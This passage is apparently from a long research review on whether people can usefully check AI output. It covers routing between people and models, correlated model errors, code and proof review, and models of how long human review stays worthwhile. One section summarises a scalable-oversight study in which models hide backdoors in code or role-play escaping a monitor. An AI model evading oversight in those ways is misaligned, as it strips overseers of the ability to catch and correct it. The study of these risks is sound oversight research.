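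On other tasks, the AI was often wrong even when its answers were consistent. A router that kept Sonnet's answer when all five of its attempts agreed missed 39 human corrections on unsafe household instructions, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time. When Sonnet's five answers were split, how often people were right also varied by task. They were right in 33 of their 50 disagreements with it on cultural knowledge, but in only 11 of 28 on reasoning puzzles.

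A router could instead use the content of a question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people did better on simple factual lookups and at recognising social manipulation, while AI did better on chains of facts and technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned these patterns into instructions for a language model that assigned each new question to people or the AI. On average across the eight tasks, this router scored about 1 point lower than the AI alone, a difference well within chance. It scored 4.6 points higher than the AI at judging deceptive messages but 6.9 points lower on cultural knowledge. Patterns that seem sensible in one set of disagreements may not hold in the next.

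Small errors in handling the data could also produce effects as large as those the studies were looking for. On one task, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unassisted answers per question but only three assisted ones. This made unassisted people look better, because larger groups vote more accurately. On another task, their software discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them. They corrected both problems before publishing.

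### Where people caught what the model missed

These are the results by task for unassisted people and Sonnet on the test questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies:

| Task | People | Sonnet | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe household instructions | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Judging whether a message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
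| Factual questions that need a search | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Cultural knowledge | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Predicting which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| Judging whether an AI agent acted suspiciously | about 61% | 68.9% | 16.0% | about 24% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| Deciding when groups should be treated differently | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

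People had a clear lead only on household instructions. When the instructions spelled out the objects and actions involved, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. Their lead on unsafe instructions was smaller against Gemini, with people correctly refusing 20 that Gemini accepted and Gemini correctly refusing 8 that people accepted.

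In judging whether messages were deceptive, people helped by being more lenient. In one group of messages, Sonnet wrongly labeled 31 honest messages as deceptive that people judged correctly, while people wrongly labeled only two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive messages that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. In both tasks, some of the disagreement seems to come from how readily people and the model use the labels "unsafe" or "deceptive". A developer who knew this could adjust the model to need fewer human corrections.

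Sonnet's errors on cultural knowledge questions may have an even simpler fix. Each question listed several statements to mark true or false, and in 93% of questions only one was true. People won 96 disagreements with Sonnet and lost 23 when it marked more than one statement as true, but won only 20 and lost 133 when it marked exactly one. Telling the model that usually only one statement is true might remove many of its errors without human review.

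### How much of the opportunity is luck

On questions with two possible answers, a coin toss would be right on about half of the AI's errors, so an opportunity of 10% or 20% does not necessarily show that people know something the AI does not.

The task with the largest opportunity in the study by Xu and colleagues shows the problem. People read records of an AI agent's work and judged whether it had behaved suspiciously. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 27 of the 64 test records, and people were right on 14 of those, so the opportunity was 21.9% (14 of 64). Random guessing would have got 13 or 14 of the 27 right on average. People also got only 13 of the other 37 right, so there is no sign that they were good at the task.

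The labels for this task add to the doubt because they seem to record whether the agent succeeded at its hidden task, and an agent that tried and failed may still have acted suspiciously. In one record, the AI's verdict of "suspicious" appeared to have misled raters, but Shi and colleagues read the record and found the misconduct. In such cases, a person who misses the misconduct is credited with correcting the AI.

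About half of the items in their own study had only two possible answers. On the task of predicting which reply a user preferred, tossing a coin would have given an opportunity of 23.3%, compared with 17.0% for people. On household instructions, a coin would also have given a slightly higher opportunity than people, 10.9% compared with 10.0%, but its risk would have been about 39%, compared with 3.6% for people.

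Routing probably failed partly because of luck, since no router can tell in advance which guesses will be right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a related effect among models alone. It compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that no model got right. With dozens of models and only a few options, one model will often pick the right answer by chance.

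### A second model as the reviewer

An organisation could also have a second AI model check the first one's answers. This is cheaper than using people, but it works badly if both models make the same mistakes.

Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide, using a correlation that is 0 when two sources' errors are unrelated and 1 when they coincide exactly. It was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini and 0.41 between people and a model. The two models were wrong together on 25.1% of the test questions, while people and either model were wrong together on about 21% to 22%. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight tasks, despite being less accurate overall. Some of this independence is again due to chance, since random guessing also produces errors unrelated to anyone else's.

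Other studies find that models share many of their errors:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, about double the rate expected by chance or more.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.
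- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than it might seem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the two accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

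*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both would accept 9.8% of them at the higher correlation and 8.2% at the lower one. The reduction is small because both models would accept 4% even if their errors were unrelated. In practice, pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the judgements, and slightly increased it with another.

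*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both report that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. This is a reason to keep people as a separate check, but a limited one, because better models can share a larger proportion of their errors than the weaker pair and still let through far fewer false claims. By the formula, two models that each accept only 5% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.60, would both accept about 3.1% of them.

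People can also judge independently of the models without being useful as checkers. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people without special training and four models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another and largely unrelated to people's. On pictures from the hardest generator, the models caught only 5.9% of the fakes, which left many errors to correct, but people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance. The models never called a real photograph fake, so replacing their verdicts with human guesses would have caught more fakes but also rejected many real photographs.

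### Why 8.9% and 12.7% are not a trend

The second study used newer models than the first and found a larger opportunity. This doesn't show that people are becoming more useful, because the two teams selected their tasks in nearly opposite ways. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI substantially outperformed ordinary people. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, and required a trial model to score below 70%. They rejected candidate tasks most often because models had nearly solved them. On two rejected tasks, the model scored about 96%, which would have limited the opportunity to about 4%.

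The first study's opportunity figure of 8.9% excludes the factual questions on which GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%. Including them would lower the figure to less than 8%. Neither number is an estimate of how often people could correct an AI in everyday use.

A better comparison uses the two benchmarks that appear in both studies:

| Task and model | AI accuracy | Opportunity | Share of AI errors that people got right |
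|---|---|---|---|
| Web-search questions: Sonnet 4.6 | 81.2% | 10.0% | 53% |
| Web-search questions: GPT-5-mini | 86.7% | 6.1% | 46% |
| Web-search questions: Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2% | 4.1% | 38% |
| Suspicious agents: GPT-5-mini | 57.8% | 21.9% | 52% |
| Suspicious agents: Sonnet 4.6 | 68.9% | 16.0% | 52% |
| Suspicious agents: Gemini 3 Flash | 71.7% | 12.3% | 43% |

On both tasks, the opportunity was smaller with a more accurate model, mainly because it made fewer errors to correct. The last column suggests that the remaining errors may also be harder for people, but each percentage comes from only 24 to 45 errors, and the two studies used different raters. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the opportunity with a current leading model is probably even smaller.

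### Experts and stronger models

The raters in both studies were not specialists. No study appears to have repeated these tests with experts and a leading model, but three other studies cover parts of the question.

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the majority view of 48 experts with two small models, trained for the purpose, on 89 pitches for management research. Only the experts were right on 13 pitches, only the AI on 32, both on 24 and neither on 20. The opportunity was therefore 14.6% (13 of 89), larger than in either of the main studies. But the experts were right on 39% of the pitches the AI got wrong and 43% of those it got right, so they had no special ability to catch its errors. They would have made poor reviewers, because their overall accuracy was 42%, against 63% for the AI.

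Experts did far better in *EuroExec* (2026), which posed 413 complex questions about business decisions to six leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Human experts solved more than 90% of them and the best models about half. The opportunity must have been at least about 40%, because it can't be smaller than the human lead. The questions had no single right answer, and human experts graded the responses, so the grading may have favoured the way experts write. Even so, this large gap is the best evidence here that skilled people could still correct strong models in some kinds of work during 2026.

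Results from scientific peer review are more mixed. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. Two other models did about as well as the best human reviewers.

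Yet the AI and human reviewers mostly raised different points. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did, and 26% of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised. The overlap between AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between humans. The scientists also identified 16 weaknesses particular to the AI reviewers, including a poor grasp of normal practice in specialised fields.

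Peer review also avoids the problem that the routers failed to solve, because an editor can send the author both a human review and an AI one instead of choosing between them. The author must then deal with every mistaken criticism, though, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether combined reviews would be worth that effort.

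## Software and mathematics: reviewing work that a program can partly check

In software and mathematics, a program can do part of the checking. Programmers write automated tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and have a computer check every step.

A test suite covers only the inputs its writers thought of, and a formal proof establishes only the theorem exactly as stated. Reviewers can let the program catch many routine errors, but they still have to judge whether the tests or the theorem capture what was intended.

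### Bugs caught and bugs invented

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people, an AI reviewer, and the two together reviewed short Python programs written by ChatGPT. The AI reviewer, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model that OpenAI had trained to point out faults. The people were contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI and reported a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review.

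Contractors had planted subtle bugs in one set of programs, and OpenAI had asked them to make sure an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. The other set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Both sets therefore favoured people over AI critics. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, judges who did not know who had written each review preferred the AI's to the human's 63% of the time.

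McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know particular code libraries, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The researchers added that better human reviewers surely existed, but these were the people OpenAI was using.

The AI critics also reported many more bugs that did not exist. Longer reviews included more real bugs but also more invented ones, and the researchers could adjust this trade-off. For each program, they generated 28 candidate reviews, scored them with a model trained to predict human ratings, and added a bonus for every passage a review commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer reviews.

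In the combined arrangement, contractors started from CriticGPT's review and edited it:

| Reviewer | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractors editing CriticGPT's review | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

CriticGPT alone did not match the teams on both measures at once at any setting of the bonus. This is a form of complementarity, although its value depends on how much a false alarm matters. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mainly by removing false claims.

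That job matters more as code improves. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic finds 8 of them but raises false alarms on 30 of the other 90. If a person then dismisses 20 of the false alarms and, by mistake, one real report, 7 real reports and 10 false ones remain. If AI-written code improves until only one program in 100 has a serious bug, the same critic will raise about 41 false alarms for every bug it finds. Somebody has to filter them, which becomes very tedious. A better critic would raise fewer false alarms and leave the person less to do. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this has probably already happened to some extent.

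CriticGPT also found faults in ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without AI help, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favor, because the first group contained only answers it had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted its critiques too readily.

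### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI's change to the code, or patch, counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. For three of these projects, four active maintainers, the people who decide which patches enter a project, reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and they did not know which patches came from people.

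They would have accepted 68% of the human patches. For AI patches that had passed the tests, the published averages imply a rate just under 40%. If the human rate is the realistic maximum, roughly half of those AI patches were not good enough.

Some of the rejected patches had passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Valid solutions rarely failed the tests. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

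The mix of faults changed with newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, passed on 63. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without working properly. With Claude Opus 4, more of the unacceptable patches were rejected only for poor code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

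It is unclear whether maintainers' judgment was becoming more or less important. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, after adjusting for the human baseline, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4 points, with a standard error of 12. Even Sonnet 4.5 is now far behind the leading models.

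The experiment also put the AI at a disadvantage because each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks.

The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human patches. That error rate would be disastrous for a radiologist choosing between two diagnoses, because overriding a right answer would mean replacing it with a wrong one, as the break-even formula assumes. When a maintainer rejects a good patch, its author usually just has to do another round of work. Code review can therefore be worthwhile with many more false rejections, provided that the delays do less harm than the bugs it prevents would have done.

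Many projects nevertheless accept AI code without this check. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 AI-agent patches accepted between 7 May and 5 June 2026 by projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Each project belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, which are users' bookmarks. GitHub showed no human reviewer for 44.3% of the patches. The person directing the agent may have read the code before submitting it, but the records would not show this. The reviewed share ranged from 33.3% for patches by Claude Code to 87.5% for those by Cursor. Projects accepted half of the patches by OpenAI's Codex within 11 minutes.

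### What a proof checker guarantees

Tests check only a sample of a program's behaviour, whereas a proof checker can confirm a mathematical claim for every case it covers. The most widely used checker in recent AI work is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct. Definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean are all written as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked.

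Nobody therefore has to read the proof to know that the formal statement is true, which matters because formal proofs can be enormous. In the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that mathematicians call the ratio of a formal proof's length to the human version's the "de Bruijn factor". A reader commenting on the post puts the factor at around 1,000 for three recent formalisations in the theory of computation. Large teams once wrote formal proofs by hand, but AI can now generate them.

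Even running the checker can be difficult. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to check Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which then had 13 million lines. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. A mistake in the statement being proved is more likely, though, and no improvement to the checker will catch it.

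By Fermat's theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives, as a simple example, a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a properly formed statement but would reject any attempted proof, which would expose the mistake.

A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because a valid proof may exist and Lean will accept it. Only a reader who knows the intended theorem can notice that something is missing.

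Sometimes the formal code leaves out a paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematics papers, 722 by Xena's count. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38, or one in eight, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

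Checking the statement can also take a long time. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. At an assumed speed of 200 lines an hour, a person would need about 28 hours to read the definitions and more than 1,250 hours to read everything. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

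The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had described the wrong group, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This reasoning works for a complete list but gives much less protection against a definition that is too broad.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, its proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof has a written part and a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. The written part runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, and the committee planned to release the Lean version first.

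The committee gave its conclusions in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Its members concentrated on whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. They did not think the hard question was whether the formal proof was valid, because a computer settles that. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues had described checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal and informal versions agreed.

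They found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. People improved the checking of a proof that no person had managed to produce by specifying more precisely what a solution had to satisfy. It is not known how an AI reviewer would have done at the same task.

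The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean cannot detect this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas. Reviewers need to know the literature to recognise where an idea came from.

Both issues came up with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published proof narrowed the claim OpenAI had first announced. Hours before that announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People had to compare the projects and their history to work out who deserved how much credit.

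### How quickly people understood the new proofs

Reviewers can accept that a theorem is true long before they understand why. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the quicker cases. The hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2*ᶜⁿ* steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables.

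In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that beats any such limit, with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible method. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. OpenAI planned to work with three specialists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the result. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes another simplification, which came a month later.

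People also had to explain what the result means, because readers could not learn that from Lean accepting the proof. In OpenAI's method, the exponent is roughly *n* multiplied by a factor of log log *n* / √(log *n*), ignoring a constant. With natural logarithms, this factor is about 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰, so the bound does not imply a large speed-up in practice. Fortnow points out that the method gives nothing new for well-known problems such as the travelling salesman. Many results that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but they may still be true.

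Anthropic released its own refutation. The page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says that humans understand only "some parts". The formal check therefore covered more of the result than the people publishing it understood.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture took experts longer to understand. The conjecture is about which problems remain hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released a proof with Lean code in early October 2026. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She spent the next few weeks studying it with several leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra, and by the end of the month she was explaining it in talks, according to her husband's blog (Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*).

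Other researchers whose open problems AI solved had similar experiences. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it. The proof started where his own 2016 paper had stopped. *Even more on AI and math* describes the AI's proof of another problem as hard to follow because it gave little intuition and introduced a lot of notation. A human mathematician would probably have given up on such a complicated argument and looked for a simpler one.

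These cases are too few to show how long experts usually need, and people write about the most striking results. They do suggest that a formal proof lets specialists look for the main idea without first checking whether the argument is correct, which may have made it easier to simplify the refutation so quickly.

### When checking is easier than producing

3-SAT also shows why people can check some answers they could never have found. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. If an AI gives one that works, a person can confirm it by going through the conditions once. But if the AI answers that no combination works, nobody knows a comparably short check that works in every case.

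In code review, too, a critic that reports a bug can supply an input that makes the program fail, which the reviewer can run, but a report of no bugs gives the reviewer nothing specific to test. This may be why OpenAI's contractors were useful for rejecting false bug reports but poor at finding bugs on their own.

Checking can mean very different kinds of work even within one project:

| Claim | What a reviewer has to do |
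|---|---|
| This input makes the program fail | Run the program |
| This proof establishes the formal statement | Run the proof checker |
| The formal statement matches the intended theorem | Read the definitions and try stronger tests |
| The program has no serious bugs | Search for bugs that nobody has pointed out |
| The code will be easy to maintain | Judge how people will use and change it |
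| The paper credits earlier work fairly | Know the earlier work and compare the ideas |

People can check the claims in the first two rows without being able to do the original work, so they could keep checking them however capable AI becomes, as long as they trust the program that runs the check. But they would add almost no accuracy, because the program does the checking.

People can add more by deciding whether a formal statement matches its purpose. The Yang–Mills committee could do this without being able to produce the proof, because its members knew what the theory had to satisfy. This kind of review should outlast people's ability to do the work themselves, but it becomes impractical when the definitions are too long to read or the reviewers don't understand the subject well enough to notice a missing condition. AI may also become better than people at finding missing conditions.

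Searching a program for unreported bugs requires much of the knowledge needed to write the program well. OpenAI's contractors were already worse at this than AI critics in 2024. Specialists probably kept an advantage for longer, particularly in large projects where they knew how the parts fitted together, but nothing about the task prevents AI from overtaking them as it improves.

Organisations can keep human review useful for longer by asking for work in a form that is easier to check. They can require an AI to supply a failing test when it reports a bug, or a formal proof with a short statement when it claims a theorem. For critical software, they could also ask for a proof that the program meets a written specification. A person would then review the specification instead of the whole program, but would still have to notice if it left out an important requirement.

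## How long human advantage lasts: the cases compared, models and predictions

Measuring how long people stay useful in a field requires the date when the machine overtook people working without it and the date when people last improved on the machine's results. Few fields have both dates. In the table, "one date" marks cases where the studies cover a single moment or a single generation of AI.

| Case | Machine passed unaided people | Human help last measurably beat the machine | Evidence |
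|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, games of a few hours | 1997–2004 | 2014 | Fair, but luck or hardware could explain the lead |
| Correspondence chess | 1997–2004 | 2017–2020 | Weak: single games and the rise in draws |
| Go, ordinary play | About 2016 | Never measured | None on teams |
| Everyday rain and temperature | No unaided comparison | 2012 over single models; no clear overall lead over blends in 2003 or 2012 | Strong: long records |
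| Hurricane tracks | No unaided comparison | 2025, at some ranges | Strong: every forecast scored |
| Rapid strengthening of hurricanes | No unaided comparison | 2025 | Fair: few storms |
| Chest X-rays (one date) | By 2023 | Never by reviewing; only in a calculated routing rule | Good, but for an AI from 2019 |
| Diagnosis from written cases (one date) | By late 2023 | Never in the trials | Fair: few cases, GPT-4 and GPT-4o only |
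| Fact-checking (one date) | By 2025, against online recruits | 2025 | Fair: one AI, one task |
| Mixed general tasks (one date) | By 2026, against online recruits | 2026, by about 1 point | Weak: selected tasks, no specialists |
| Bugs in short programs (one date) | By 2024, against contractors | 2024, by removing false alarms | Fair: long out-of-date AI |
| Mathematical proofs (one date) | 2026, on many open problems | 2026, in checking what a theorem stated | Anecdotal: no AI reviewer to compare |
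| Complex business decisions (one date) | Not by 2026 | Not tested; experts alone were ahead | Fair: human graders may have favoured experts |

Chess is the only case where it is reasonably clear both when machines surpassed humans and when human help stopped being useful. The gap was 10 to 17 years in games of a few hours and 13 to 23 years in correspondence chess.

The cases with only one date don't show how long the human advantage lasted. In most of them, the AI was already ahead when researchers first compared it with people, so it may have overtaken them earlier. No one has published a repeat of the fact-checking or code-review experiments with a current model, so nobody knows whether people would still improve the results.

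People in these cases tended to help most when they knew something the machine did not, and least when they judged the same evidence. Radiologists, for example, had the patient's history, but they misused a prediction based on the X-ray they were reading.

### When helping comes before replacing

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this idea mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A person and an AI both estimate an unknown number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Each gets some of the many available clues and averages them. Every clue is the right number plus some random error. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

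An estimate based on more clues is more precise, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *H* be the precision of the person's clues, *A* the precision of the AI's, and *P* the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. The average squared error is 1/(*P* + *H*) for the person alone and 1/(*P* + *A*) for the AI alone.

A perfectly rational reviewer would work out which part of the AI's estimate was new, use only that, and so improve on the AI however good it became. Independent information can help a great deal, as the paper shows with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. Suppose a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Given only one positive flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are unrelated, the chance is 83.1%.

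Amin and colleagues then assume a more realistic reviewer, who treats the AI's estimate as independent even when it rests partly on the same clues. This reviewer counts the shared clues twice. With *T* = *P* + *H* + *A*, the average squared error becomes

1/*T* + 2*λA*/*T*².

Comparing this with the other two errors gives two thresholds. The AI helps the person once *A* exceeds (*P* + *H*)(2*λ* − 1), which is always true if the overlap is below half. The AI alone does better than the reviewer once 2*λA*(*P* + *A*) exceeds *HT*.

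Complementarity is possible only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. These are the thresholds when *P* and *H* are equal, with the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's:

| Overlap | AI starts to help at | AI alone does better above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Any level | 5.7 |
| 25% | Any level | 2.6 |
| 50% | Any level | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
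| 70% | 0.8 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | No useful range | 1.0 |

At 75% overlap the team is never the best option, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. If the AI's precision doubled every year, a pace chosen only for illustration, the team would be the best option for about 19 months at 60% overlap and about five months at 70%.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, depends mainly on the field. If the AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, that share stays about the same. It changes when the AI gets a new kind of information or when people change what they look at. For example, a hospital that gives its model the doctor's notes will probably raise the overlap.

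According to the paper, automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep double-counting. But an AI can improve in this way only while it can reach more clues. If a doctor learns a lot at the bedside that never enters the records, the AI may run out of new clues before it crosses the replacement threshold. The doctor would then stay useful until someone found a way to give the AI that information.

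Even above the threshold, the person may know something useful. The loss comes from letting that person combine the evidence, so an organisation could instead collect the person's independent estimate and combine it with the AI's by formula. In the radiologists' case, such a formula did better than the AI alone.

The model leaves out mistakes other than double-counting evidence. The radiologists double-counted, but they also gave the AI's prediction too little weight. Amin and colleagues have not measured overlap in any real task, so their thresholds explain why the human advantage lasts longer in some cases than in others, but do not yet predict how long it will last in any of them.

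### Overseers weaker than the AI

The Bayesian model assumes that the AI is trying to be right. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied AI that tries to get past its overseer. They had language models play four games, each with a "Guard" who tries to catch or stop a "Houdini":

- In Mafia, the players talk and vote to find a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge hears two debaters and picks the right answer.
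- In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a fault that another model has hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer.

The researchers gave each model Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time.

The effect of a gap in general ability differed between games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more than the auditors, mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers.

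Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance that a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

All of the overseers were language models, so these percentages don't estimate how often a person would catch an AI. The hidden faults were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. People's chances of catching an AI probably also fall as the gap in ability grows, and it keeps growing while human abilities change slowly. How fast their chances fall should depend heavily on the task.

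They may not fall at all on some tasks. The researchers' formula includes a ceiling above which more ability makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. Similarly, someone who can already run a failing test or a proof checker correctly gains nothing from being cleverer.

### Adding costs and time

The break-even condition can also give a duration, if we assume how fast the AI improves. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. As before, a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Suppose each review costs *R*, each error that gets through costs *M*, and each spoiled right answer costs *S*. Review pays for itself if

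*ecM* − (1 − *e*)*fS* > *R*,

so it stops paying when the error rate falls below

(*R* + *fS*)/(*cM* + *fS*).

In a hypothetical example, an AI starts with an error rate of 20%, which halves every year. Reviewers fix 40% of its errors and spoil 2% of its right answers. If reviewing is free and all errors are equally harmful, review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%, which happens after about two years.

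At the start, reviewers cut the error rate from 20% to 13.6%. After two years, they cut it only from 5% to 4.9%, and after three years they raise it from 2.5% to about 3.5%.

More careful reviewers last longer. If they spoil only 0.2% of right answers, the break-even error rate is about 0.5%, and the AI takes a little over five years to reach it. But the cost of their time can remove most of that advantage:

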